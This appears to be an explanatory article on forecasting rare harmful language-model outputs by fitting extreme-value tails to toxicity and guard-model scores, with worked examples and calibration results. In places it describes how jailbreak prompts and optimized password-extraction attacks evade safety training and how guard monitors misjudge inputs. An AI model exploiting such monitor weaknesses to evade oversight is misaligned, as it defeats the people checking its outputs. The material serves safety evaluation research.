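# Harm classifier scores in forecasts of rare harmful outputs, and their errors at the extremes

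## What is a harm classifier score, and why fit a tail to it?

A harm classifier is a model that reads a text and returns a numerical score meant to show whether the text is toxic or harmful. Publishers adopted these models to sort readers' comments. Researchers now also use them to score the outputs of language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can read millions of replies. Most evaluations report only an average score. Some researchers also estimate how bad the worst outputs will be once a language model has many more users. They score the outputs of a small test, fit a curve to the highest scores, and extend the curve. This method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists and meteorologists use for floods and storms larger than any on record.

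Forecasting is useful because models receive far more queries in deployment than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smaller service that receives a million queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the model produces one harmful output a day on average. A test of 1,000 queries would find no harmful output 999 times in 1,000.

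### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 outputs as harmful or harmless and finds none harmful. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. So the test rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000. At the rates that remain possible, a million outputs could include anywhere from zero to about 3,000 harmful ones. To show in the same way that the rate is below one in a million, the reviewer would need to label about three million outputs and find all of them harmless.

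A harmless label doesn't show how close a reply came to being harmful, so a reply that began to explain how to make a poison and then broke off counts the same as a soup recipe.

A continuous score can distinguish models that a yes/no count treats as equal. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs, none scoring above 0.5. The first model's highest score is 0.02, while the second's are 0.45, 0.38 and 0.31, with more just below. A yes/no count at 0.5 gives zero for both, yet the second model seems much closer to producing an output above 0.5. How quickly its outputs become rarer as the score rises gives some idea of how many would exceed 0.5 in a larger sample. The curve is fitted only to the highest scores, but the total number of outputs also matters, because it determines whether the ten highest scores are the top 1% or the top 10%. This approach works only to the extent that a higher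 score means a more harmful text.

### From text to score

Most classifiers of this kind work in the same few steps. Akresi, in *toxic comment moderator*, describes a small example built on DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model. The network reads the text and condenses it into a list of numbers. A final layer takes weighted sums of that list and produces six logits, one for each category of toxicity. A logit z can be any number, positive or negative, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

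s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or, turned round, z = log(s / (1 − s)).

All logarithms here are natural. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.953, 6 gives 0.998 and 9 gives 0.9999. As the logit rises from 0 in equal steps, the score rises by less each time, which matters a good deal when only the highest scores are of interest.

The developer trains the network on human-labelled texts, adjusting its weights so that the score rises on texts labelled toxic and falls on the rest. Toxic texts are usually scarce in the training data, so Akresi counted them more heavily, which tends to raise scores above the frequencies they would otherwise approximate. A separate threshold for each category then turns the score into a yes or no.

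The comment-toxicity models came out of online moderation. The best known is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. The service also scores threats, insults, profanity and other attributes separately. Its documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, describes the toxicity score as the likelihood that a reader would see the comment as toxic. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs only until December 31, 2026, so nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with it afterwards. Laura Hanu, at the company Unitary, built Detoxify, a set of open, downloadable models, using data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran on toxic comments.

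Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the probability of the "unsafe" label can serve as the score. A judge is a language model that grades an output for harm, either after fine-tuning or by following instructions in a prompt. Angell and colleagues used both kinds of judge. The fine-tuned judge, from the StrongREJECT benchmark of harmful requests, returns one of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). The prompted judge, OpenAI's general model GPT-OSS-120B, graded answers for sycophancy and hallucination on a scale from 0 to 100.

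### The mathematics of a tail

Extreme value theory starts by discarding most of the data. The forecaster picks a high fitting threshold u and keeps only the observations above it. The amounts by which they pass u are the exceedances. For a wide range of distributions, whatever their shape lower down, the exceedances over a high enough threshold follow approximately the same formula, the generalized Pareto distribution:

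P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare this result to the central limit theorem, which plays the same role for averages. The scale σ stretches or shrinks the exceedances, and the tail index ξ determines the shape of their distribution. When ξ is above zero, the tail is heavy, so large values become rarer only as a power of their size. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. When ξ is below zero, the tail ends at an upper limit, u − σ/ξ.

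The table shows how much the tail depends on ξ when σ = 1. It gives the levels that one exceedance in 100 and one in 10,000 will pass.

| Tail index | Type of tail | One exceedance in 100 passes | One in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0.5 | heavy | u + 18 | u + 198 |
| ξ = 0 | exponential | u + 4.6 | u + 9.2 |
| ξ = −0.5 | ends at u + 2 | u + 1.8 | u + 1.98 |

Near the threshold these three tails look much alike. They part company exactly where the forecaster has no data.

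The theory assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and a forecast also assumes that deployment will draw from the same one. Both assumptions can fail. A hundred answers to one prompt provide less information about the tail than answers to a hundred different prompts. The distribution can also change, because users find new uses for a model and, as Jones and colleagues note, adversaries may adapt their queries to it. A forecast can be wrong even when the distribution doesn't change. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) constructs an example in which a language model is told to guard a password and 0.32% of all prompts are specially optimized attacks. A deployment set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one of these attacks, but a test set of 44 usually contained none, so a curve fitted to the test set usually describes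 only ordinary attempts and not the dangerous ones.

No statistical technique avoids this problem. Engelke and colleagues note that a region without data provides no information, so any guarantee about it requires an added assumption. The assumption here, that the pattern just above the threshold continues further up, is mild by the standards of the field.

### The Gumbel-tail line

Jones and colleagues use a simpler special case, the Gumbel-tail method, which amounts to setting ξ = 0. Write S(x) for the share of the population above the level x. With an exponential tail, the share above x is the share above the threshold, shrunk exponentially:

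S(x) = S(u) · e^(−(x − u)/σ).

Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

log S(x) = ax + b,

with slope a = −1/σ and intercept b = log S(u) + u/σ. The slope is negative, since fewer outputs lie above a higher level. The name comes from the Gumbel distribution, which the maximum of many draws follows, after rescaling, when the tail has this shape.

To fit the line, the forecaster ranks the M observations and estimates the share of the population above each of the top few. Schwarzer and Niekum estimate this share as i/(M + 1) for the i-th highest observation, so the estimate for the highest of 1,000 is 1/1001. Ordinary least squares on the ten highest points then gives a and b.

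The forecast follows in two lines of algebra. Let Q(n) be the level that one draw in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Substituting into the line gives

−log n = a·Q(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The corresponding equation in Jones and colleagues mistakenly has a minus sign before b. Their preceding line leads to a plus, and Schwarzer and Niekum have the plus.) Each tenfold increase in n raises the forecast by the same amount, 2.303/|a|. Among n independent draws, the chance that at least one exceeds Q(n) is about 63%, so the actual maximum is somewhat above Q(n) more often than not.

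### From 1,000 outputs to 100,000

Take a test of 1,000 outputs and work with logits, which have no upper limit. Suppose the ten highest fall on a straight line when plotted against log S, with the tenth at −3.0 (a score of 0.05) and the highest at −1.0 (a score of 0.27). No output comes near a decision threshold of 0.5. The estimated log S is log(10/1001) = −4.61 at the tenth and log(1/1001) = −6.91 at the highest, so

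a = (−6.91 + 4.61)/(−1.0 + 3.0) = −1.15, and b = −4.61 − 1.15 × 3.0 = −8.06.

For n = 100,000, log n is 11.51, and Q(100,000) = (11.51 − 8.06)/1.15 = 3.0, which is a score of 0.95 on the original scale. The line also forecasts how many outputs will score above the decision threshold of 0.5, although no output in the test did. A score of 0.5 is a logit of 0, where log S equals b, so the forecast fraction above the threshold is e^(−8.06), or about 1 in 3,170. That is about 32 of 100,000 outputs.

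This is a lot to infer from ten numbers, and the results are sensitive to the highest one. If the highest logit had been −0.5 instead of −1.0, with the other nine unchanged, refitting the line would raise the forecast from 3.0 to 4.1 and the count above 0.5 from 32 to 52. If it had been −1.5, the forecast would fall to 2.2 and the count to 19. Another run of the same test could easily shift the highest logit by half a unit.

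The line also has a smaller, systematic error. Schwarzer and Niekum show that with ten points and these estimated shares, it tends to overshoot even when the true tail is exactly exponential, because the highest observed scores are on average rarer than the shares assigned to them. For a tenfold extrapolation, the overshoot averages about 0.8σ, or 0.7 logits in this example.

Assuming that the line is straight, which means fixing the tail index ξ at zero, is a larger risk. With the threshold still at −3.0 and σ at 0.87 (the value that a slope of −1.15 implies), ξ = −0.2 gives a forecast for 100,000 outputs of about 0.25 on the logit scale, a score of 0.56. With ξ = 0.2, the forecast is nearly 10, a score of 0.99995. Ten observations are too few to distinguish these cases. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the large-sample standard error of an estimated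 tail index as (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of exceedances, or about 0.3 for ten exceedances and ξ near zero. Fixing ξ at zero removes that noise from the forecast but adds an assumption that the same ten points can barely test.

### Two quantities between 0 and 1

The example and Zhou's study both fit a tail to classifier scores, with one score for each output. Zhou ran four open-weight language models on 30,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Zhou then scored one continuation per prompt with Detoxify and fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the highest few per cent of scores. The population consists of outputs, and the fitted tail describes how high their scores will go.

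Jones and colleagues fitted their line to a different quantity, the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that one sampled answer to that query shows the harmful behaviour. Their population consists of queries, and they forecast how risky the riskiest query in deployment will be. All their forecasts, from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to deployments of tens of thousands, use this probability p transformed into −log(−log p). The transformed value is almost the same as the logit when p is near 1, but far more compressed when p is near 0. For example, a probability of 0.001 becomes −1.9, while its logit is −6.9.

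The classifier score and the elicitation probability are easy to confuse because both run from 0 to 1, but they can differ greatly for the same request. Suppose a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once. The elicitation probability is 0.001. The refusals may score close to 0 and the one compliant answer 0.99, so a test that samples a single answer will almost certainly record a score near 0. Angell and colleagues found many requests of this sort. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

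The two approaches also use the classifier's scores differently. When a tail is fitted to scores, the fit uses the value of every top score. Angell and colleagues' definition of a query's risk uses the judge only to sort answers into harmful and harmless, with a StrongREJECT score of 0.75 or more counting as harmful. An error that moves a score across that threshold still changes the risk estimate, but crowding among the highest scores does not, because they all count as harmful.

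Elicitation probabilities also have the practical advantage that they can be combined to give the risk across a deployment. If query i has probability p_i, and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). A thousand queries at 0.001 each give 63%. No such rule exists for scores. A forecast that the highest score will reach 0.95 gives no probability of harm until someone has checked the classifier's calibration, meaning how often texts with that score are harmful. But scores take less compute to collect. One output and one run of the classifier yield a data point, whereas measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force can take thousands of samples.

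### What the forecast needs from the score

After the scoring step, the worked example is just arithmetic on the ten highest scores. The classifier therefore has to rank outputs by harm, at least near the top. If it ranks a burst of swearing above calm, accurate instructions for a poison, those scores belong to the wrong outputs, and the line extrapolates profanity instead of harm.

The line fitted to the tail depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, so ranking outputs correctly is not quite enough. Replacing each score with its logit keeps the order but changes the spacing, which can make a bent tail straight or a straight tail bent. The forecast therefore depends partly on which scale the forecaster chooses.

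The order must also hold above the observed range. In the example, the highest logit in the test was −1.0 and the forecast was 3.0. The test contained no texts at 1.0 or 3.0, so it could not show whether texts at 3.0 are more harmful than texts at 1.0. The classifier's training data may not show this either, if the developer drew them from ordinary comments and texts like the outputs of interest are rare there.

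The tail also has to be smooth, with scores that thin out gradually and no jumps, ties or pile-ups. Sigmoid scores can saturate, so that very different texts all score just below 1. A rare group of outputs that score much higher than the rest creates a jump instead, as happened with the password attacks. A coarse judge such as StrongREJECT, which has only five possible values, leaves the ten highest outputs of a test tied at one or two levels. Ten tied points don't determine a slope, and the logit of a score of exactly 1 is infinite.

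## Does a score measure how likely harm is or how bad it is?

Fitting a tail to classifier scores assumes that a higher score means a worse output. Whether that is right depends on what the classifier's maker meant the score to measure. A score of 0.9 could mean at least three things. It may be the probability that the text breaks a rule, so that about nine in ten texts scored 0.9 are violations. It may be the share of readers who would call that particular text toxic. Or it may measure severity, with 0.9 being nine-tenths of the way from harmless to the worst the scale allows.

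A mild insult can be very likely to break a rule without being very severe. If everybody agrees that "you are a fool" is rude, and the rule forbids rudeness, then the probability that it breaks the rule and the share of readers who would say it does are both close to 1, but its severity might be 0.2.

The probability that a comment is labelled toxic also differs from the share of readers who would call it toxic when several people vote on the label. Suppose 80% of readers would call a comment toxic, and a developer labels it by the majority vote of five random readers. The chance of at least three "toxic" votes is 94%. A perfect classifier would return 0.8 if it predicted one reader's opinion and 0.94 if it predicted the panel's verdict. The label also depends on which readers are chosen. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues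 (2020) gave five trained annotators the same 1,000 tweets and Perspective's definition of toxicity. One annotator found 12 toxic tweets and another found 103.

### What the makers intend

Perspective's toxicity score is meant to be the share of readers who would see a comment as toxic. In its documentation's example, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would see it that way. Perspective lists "severe toxicity" as a separate attribute, so the ordinary score doesn't have to distinguish bad comments from very bad ones. A user asked Detoxify's maintainers whether its scores were probabilities like Perspective's or measured how toxic a text is. They answered that the scores were probabilities and suggested 0.7 as a starting decision threshold.

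The training labels make it hard for a score to measure how bad a comment is. The competition data behind the Detoxify model that Zhou used labels each comment as either toxic or not, so a mild insult and a death threat both count as 1. Training pushes both logits up, but nothing in the "toxic" label pushes the threat's logit higher. The gap between them depends on how easily the network can distinguish each one from harmless comments, which is easy for blunt swearing.

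Google's *Moderate text*, the guide to a Google Cloud moderation service, warns that the service's confidence scores indicate whether a text belongs to a category, not how severe the text is. Google compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up." The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader may find the second more violent.

Google reports separate probability and severity scores for its Gemini models. In a sample response in *Safety and content filters*, dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43. Two other categories in the sample rank in opposite order on the two scales. Sexual content has about twice the probability of hate speech (0.23 against 0.11) but about a third of its severity (0.09 against 0.28).

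OpenAI has changed how it describes its moderation scores. It once told developers not to interpret them as probabilities, according to older documentation that a forum user quotes in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI introduced calibrated scores, which it said represent the probability of a policy violation more accurately. Its current guide, *Moderation*, defines a score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in a category. None of these descriptions treats the score as a measure of severity. OpenAI instead gives graver content a separate category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. OpenAI also notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so some of the highest-scoring outputs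 in a test may be refusals.

Microsoft and Amazon use the word severity. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines it by the consequences of showing the content, on a scale from 0 to 7 with an example for every level. For violence, "Some people just need to be slapped" is level 3, direct instructions for harming specific people are level 5, and praise for extreme violence is level 7. A forecaster who worries more about usable instructions than about ugly opinions might well rate the instructions above the praise.

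AWS's *Score definitions* for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, describes the severity score as a property of the content, not the model's certainty. But it defines the score as how strongly the content matches a category's criteria, which seems to fall somewhere between certainty and harm. For example, a crude insult can match the "insults" category perfectly while doing little harm.

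A judge can also mix severity with a different kind of likelihood, the chance that harm follows in the real world. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a judge grades answers on four levels. It gives the top grade if the worst-case harm is severe or if moderate harm is very likely, so two very different answers can both get the top grade.

### Scores from an answer token

Guard models produce a label as text, so researchers have to extract a number from the model's next-word probabilities. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) sets out a common way to do it. The prompt asks for a one-token answer, U for unsafe or S for safe. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) Before answering, the network assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers keep only the two they need:

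p_U = e^(ℓ_U) / (e^(ℓ_U) + e^(ℓ_S)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the score by e^(ℓ_U) gives the sigmoid of ℓ_U − ℓ_S. The logit of the score is therefore the difference between the two token logits, and a tail fit on the logit scale extrapolates this difference.

The calculation ignores every other token. If the model gives U a probability of 9% and S a probability of 1%, and spreads the remaining 90% over other words, the score is 0.9. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes IBM's guard models, which recover some of the ignored probability by adding up the probabilities of all likely first tokens that contain "yes", and likewise for "no".

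Such a score measures the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe". Fine-tuning makes this probability correlate with harm, but only weakly for some inputs. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that an input containing only the word "unsafe" could make many guard models confidently answer "unsafe". Llama Guard models were also more likely to label a blank reply, which can't harm anyone, as unsafe when the prompt before it was unsafe.

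### The most certain output need not be the worst

Zhou defines the quantity in the tail fit as a severity, where higher means worse, but then uses Detoxify's toxicity probability for it. This is a problem near the top of the scale, where a fictional murder threat scores 0.9956 (a logit of 5.4), a rant about a football club scores 0.9951 (5.3) and a quoted argument full of swearing scores 0.9978 (6.1). The logit scale spreads these scores out without adding any information about severity, and it puts the quoted argument well ahead of the murder threat.

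MIT Technology Review found worse mismatches in an early test of Perspective. "Trump sucks" scored 96%, while "race war now" scored 24% and a denial of the Holocaust 21%. Jigsaw has updated its models since then, but it still defines toxicity in terms of rudeness, and instructions for making a poison needn't be rude. A classifier with a category for illicit advice is better suited to such instructions, but its score can still fail to reflect severity. OpenAI's own example for that category is the phrase "how to shoplift", which fits the category as well as instructions for making a poison do.

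If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the expected number of harmful outputs is their sum, and the far end of the tail adds very little to it. Vidgen and colleagues give the example of 50 tweets, each with a 0.2 probability of toxicity, of which about 10 should be toxic. By the same arithmetic, a thousand outputs at 0.05 add 50 expected violations, while raising the single highest score from 0.95 to 0.998 adds 0.048. In the previous section's worked example, the forecast was that one output in 100,000 would score above 0.95. On this reading, such an output would almost certainly break the rule, but it wouldn't necessarily do more damage than one at 0.6.

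Researchers can build a score for severity, but they need different labels. According to SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, a university repost of a competition announcement, Jigsaw asked entrants to score about 14,000 comments and compared the results with people's judgments of which comment in a pair was worse, rather than whether either was toxic.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) goes further and combines ten ratings of each comment into one continuous score, using a model from educational testing:

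log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

Here p_k is the probability that a rater gives the comment label k on one of the ten questions. θ is the comment's hate speech score, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is how strict the rater is about calling something hateful, and τ_k is the difficulty of the step up to label k. If θ rises by one unit, the odds of the next label up multiply by 2.7, for every rater and every question. A unit therefore means the same thing anywhere on the scale, and no maker of a toxicity score promises that. The scale should also stay the same whichever raters and questions produce it, a requirement that *Rating the Raters* (2026) calls invariance. A tail fitted to θ would at least describe severity. But the ratings have a ceiling, because ten questions can't separate two comments that every rater marks at the maximum on all ten.

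### Scales with few steps

Severity scales often have only a few values, which creates a different problem for a tail fit. Bedrock returns 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. Suppose 1,000 outputs include none at 1.0, three at 0.8 and twelve at 0.6. The ten highest are then the three at 0.8 and an arbitrary seven of the twelve at 0.6. The Gumbel-tail line through these ten points has a slope of −6.5, and extending it to 100,000 outputs gives a highest score of 1.6, on a scale that ends at 1. Fitting to logits instead gives 0.995, which Bedrock never returns.

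A larger test wouldn't fix this, because Bedrock has only three possible values above a fitting threshold of 0.5, however many outputs the forecaster has. More data would improve the estimated share of outputs at each value but wouldn't add new points along the line.

Errors of a single level can also have a large effect on a forecast. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes guard models that sort combinations of images and text into five risk levels. One of them chose the exact level 70% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but one level is a quarter of the scale, and a tail fit can depend on a few outputs at the top.

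The generalized Pareto distribution is continuous and so doesn't allow ties. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) propose discrete versions of it in *Discrete Extremes*. *An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data* (2022) adds that many ties make the fitting threshold harder to choose, and offers a model that needs no threshold. These methods suit counts, such as road accidents, where a higher value is always possible. On a scale with a top level, every output worse than the worst example in the guidelines gets the same score, and no distribution can recover the differences between them. The forecaster can still report the share of outputs at each level without fitting a curve.

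### What survives a change of scale

When a score can take many values, there is also a choice of scale, because any increasing function of the score, such as its logit, ranks the outputs in the same order. The table shows five outputs on the original and logit scales.

| Output | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 6.91 |
| B | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.20 | −1.39 |
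| Mean | 0.72 | 2.46 |

The five outputs have the same order on both scales, so the median output is C on both. The share of outputs above a threshold also stays the same if the threshold is converted too. Three of the five outputs exceed a score of 0.8, and the same three exceed the corresponding logit of 1.39.

Converting scores to logits does not preserve their mean. The mean logit is 2.46, which corresponds to a score of 0.92, while the mean score is 0.72. Averaging the highest value for each prompt can even change which model looks worse. Suppose one model's highest-scoring outputs for two prompts are A and D, while another model's highest-scoring output for each prompt has the same score as C. The second model looks worse if we average scores (0.90 against 0.75), but the first looks worse if we average logits (3.45 against 2.20).

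The tail index also differs between logits and scores. Suppose the logits z have an exponential tail with scale σ, so the share above a level t shrinks like e^(−t/σ). Near the top of the range, 1 − s is approximately e^(−z), so a score within a small distance d of 1 needs a logit above −log d. The share of such outputs shrinks like d^(1/σ). A generalized Pareto tail with an upper limit shrinks like d^(−1/ξ) as it approaches that limit, and matching the exponents gives ξ = −σ. With the σ of 0.87 from the worked example, the same outputs have a tail index of 0 for logits and −0.87 for scores. Zhou's estimates for the top 1% of one model's outputs were −0.18 for logits and −1.01 for scores.

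Oceanographers have the same difficulty with waves. In *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010) analysed both the height of North Sea waves and its square, which is proportional to the drag on an offshore platform. The tail index was −0.12 for the height, which implies that wave height has an upper limit, and 0.11 for its square, which implies that it has none. The forecast of the wave height reached once in 100 years was 14.7 metres using the height and 16.3 metres using its square, after conversion back to heights. A linear change of units, such as metres to feet, would not have changed the tail index.

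The effect on the worked example is larger. Fitting the line to the ten outputs' scores instead of their logits keeps the outputs in the same order, but it lowers the forecast for 100,000 outputs from 0.95 to 0.69 and the expected number above 0.5 from 32 to 7. The choice of scale affects the extrapolated share above a threshold, though not the observed share. Wadsworth and colleagues treat the scale as another unknown and estimate it along with the tail, so that the forecast includes the uncertainty about it. That seems right in principle, although ten points would hardly be enough to estimate another parameter.

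### The case for using the score anyway

A classifier costs very little to run. OpenAI's moderation service is free within rate limits, and anyone can download Detoxify. A fixed version gives the same text the same score every time, apart from small numerical differences, whereas five annotators can disagree about most of what they flag. A researcher can therefore score every output of two models by the same standard and compare them. Hosted services are less consistent because their models can change. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration.

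On average, the score also rises with human judgement. When Vidgen and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the majority vote of their annotators, the area under the curve was 0.899, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic tweet outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. The area was 0.745 for an older hate speech classifier. The accuracy of OpenAI's scores varies more by category. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an average precision, a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect, of 0.95 for sexual content but 0.64 for threatening harassment.

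These results support using a score to find outputs that probably break a rule. They are weaker evidence that the score measures severity, although within one narrow category, such as threats, the clearer cases may often be the worse ones. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that such scores are usually ordinal, meaning that a higher score indicates a higher chance of abuse, but doubling the score doesn't mean the abuse is twice as likely or twice as strong. Their test used 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the whole range of scores, so only 50 scored above 0.95.

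## How well calibrated are the scores, and what is known about the top of the range?

A classifier is perfectly calibrated on a population of texts if, among the texts with any given score, the harmful share equals the score. With Y = 1 for a harmful text and Y = 0 for a harmless one, the condition is

P(Y = 1, given a score of s) = s.

Calibration depends on the population as well as the classifier, so scores that are well calibrated for newspaper comments may not be for chatbot replies. Calibrated scores also aren't necessarily useful. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that gives every output a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are all the same, so they have no tail to fit.

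The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines as the average distance between the score and the true share of harmful texts at that score. To estimate it, researchers sort N labelled texts into bins by score and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |h_b − s_b|,

where bin b holds n_b texts, h_b is the share of them that is harmful, and s_b is their average score.

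### Large errors with little weight

The ECE formula weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the texts, so a bin with few texts has little effect on the ECE. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 outputs score near 0.95 and only 30% of them are harmful. The gap is 0.65, but the weight is 0.0001, so this bin adds 0.000065 to the ECE. If none of the 100 were harmful, it would add 0.000095. Scores that were too high by 0.0001 on the other 999,900 outputs would add slightly more than that. A classifier could therefore have an ECE of 0.1%, far better than any guard model discussed below, even if most of the outputs that determine the tail fit were harmless.

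The choice of bins can make this worse. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) plots the calibration of judges in five bins with equal numbers of texts. With a million outputs, each bin would hold 200,000, and the 100 high scorers would barely affect the top bin's average. Equal-width bins separate high scores from low ones, but they are coarse at the top of the range, where a tail fit needs detail. With 15 bins, the top one runs from 0.933 to 1, so it includes both 0.94 and 0.99999, although their logits are 2.8 and 11.5.

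Studies of guard models usually bin predictions by confidence, meaning the probability of whichever label the model chose. A score of 0.02 is a "safe" label with 98% confidence, so it goes in the same bin as a score of 0.98. When most texts are harmless, the top confidence bin consists mainly of very low scores. A small error in that bin may only mean that the guard classifies harmless texts correctly.

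### What Perspective's scores meant on election tweets

Vidgen and colleagues made an early measurement that covered the whole range of scores. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, and chose 1,000 for annotators to label. They spread these evenly over Perspective's scale, because a random sample would have contained few high scores. They then fitted a curve to predict the annotators' majority verdict from the score. A tweet that scored about 0.7 had a probability of about 0.2 of being judged toxic. The curves for the individual annotators were also well below the scores, so one lenient annotator can't explain the gap.

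Vidgen and colleagues used a second sample of 1,000 tweets to test a hate speech classifier by Davidson and colleagues. Its calibration curve never rose above 0.4, so even the tweets it scored highest were probably not hateful. Vidgen and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the training data, which Davidson and colleagues had gathered by searching for keywords.

Such errors can greatly change a count. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received about 3,700 tweets, of which two scored above 0.8 and ten scored above 0.7. If the true rate of toxicity for scores between 0.7 and 0.8 was 0.2 or a little more, only about two of the eight tweets in that range were toxic.

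Vidgen and colleagues tested the fitted curve on a held-back fifth of the labelled tweets, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 label. The raw scores produced 0.25, as would a score of 0.5 for every tweet, and recalibration lowered this to 0.06. The improvement would probably be smaller on the full 8.93 million tweets, because the even sampling gave high and middling scores far more weight than they have in the population.

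Jigsaw had already calibrated Perspective's scores, which Vidgen and colleagues understood to be mainly a way to keep 0.8 useful as a cutoff when the model changed. The scores were still inaccurate for tweets to British politicians. Evidence about scores above 0.95 is also limited, because it comes from 50 tweets. If half of them were toxic, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 36% to 64%. Fifty tweets also can't show how the rate changes between 0.95 and 0.999, where the highest of several million scores may well lie.

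### Nine guard models and three repairs

Guard models are also miscalibrated, even though their developers trained them on conversations with language models. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve public benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. On users' prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard. On replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier from the HarmBench project. An ECE of 20% could mean, for example, that a guard is 95% confident on average but right only 75% of the time. Several guards made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

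Much of this overconfidence is in the low scores, which a tail fit leaves out. On one benchmark, the first Llama Guard flagged 0.8% of the harmless replies but missed 67.3% of the harmful ones. A curve fitted to this guard's highest scores would therefore describe only the kinds of harm that it detects.

Liu and colleagues also tested prompts from jailbreak attacks, which disguise or alter a request to get past a model's safety training. WildGuard still classified these prompts well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. The first Llama Guard's ECE was 69.3%. Calibration errors were smaller on replies to the attacks, from 12.1% to 30.8%, which helps a forecaster who scores only outputs, but they varied with the language model that wrote the reply. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on 62 replies from Qwen and 39.4% on 33 replies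 from Zephyr, though some of that difference is noise because the samples are so small.

All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's replies to the attacks, because GPT-4 had clearly refused. Most replies in a test of any well-behaved model will be clear refusals, so the ECE will be very low even if the guard misjudges the rare reply that isn't a refusal.

The researchers then tried three corrections that leave the guard unchanged. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, which they chose using a small labelled benchmark of prompts. Contextual calibration gives the guard an input without content, such as a blank, and corrects for any bias towards "safe" or "unsafe". Batch calibration estimates the same bias from the guard's average prediction on a batch of unlabelled texts. The table gives the average ECE on replies, in per cent.

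| Guard model | Unrepaired | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
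| MD-Judge | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |
| WildGuard | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |

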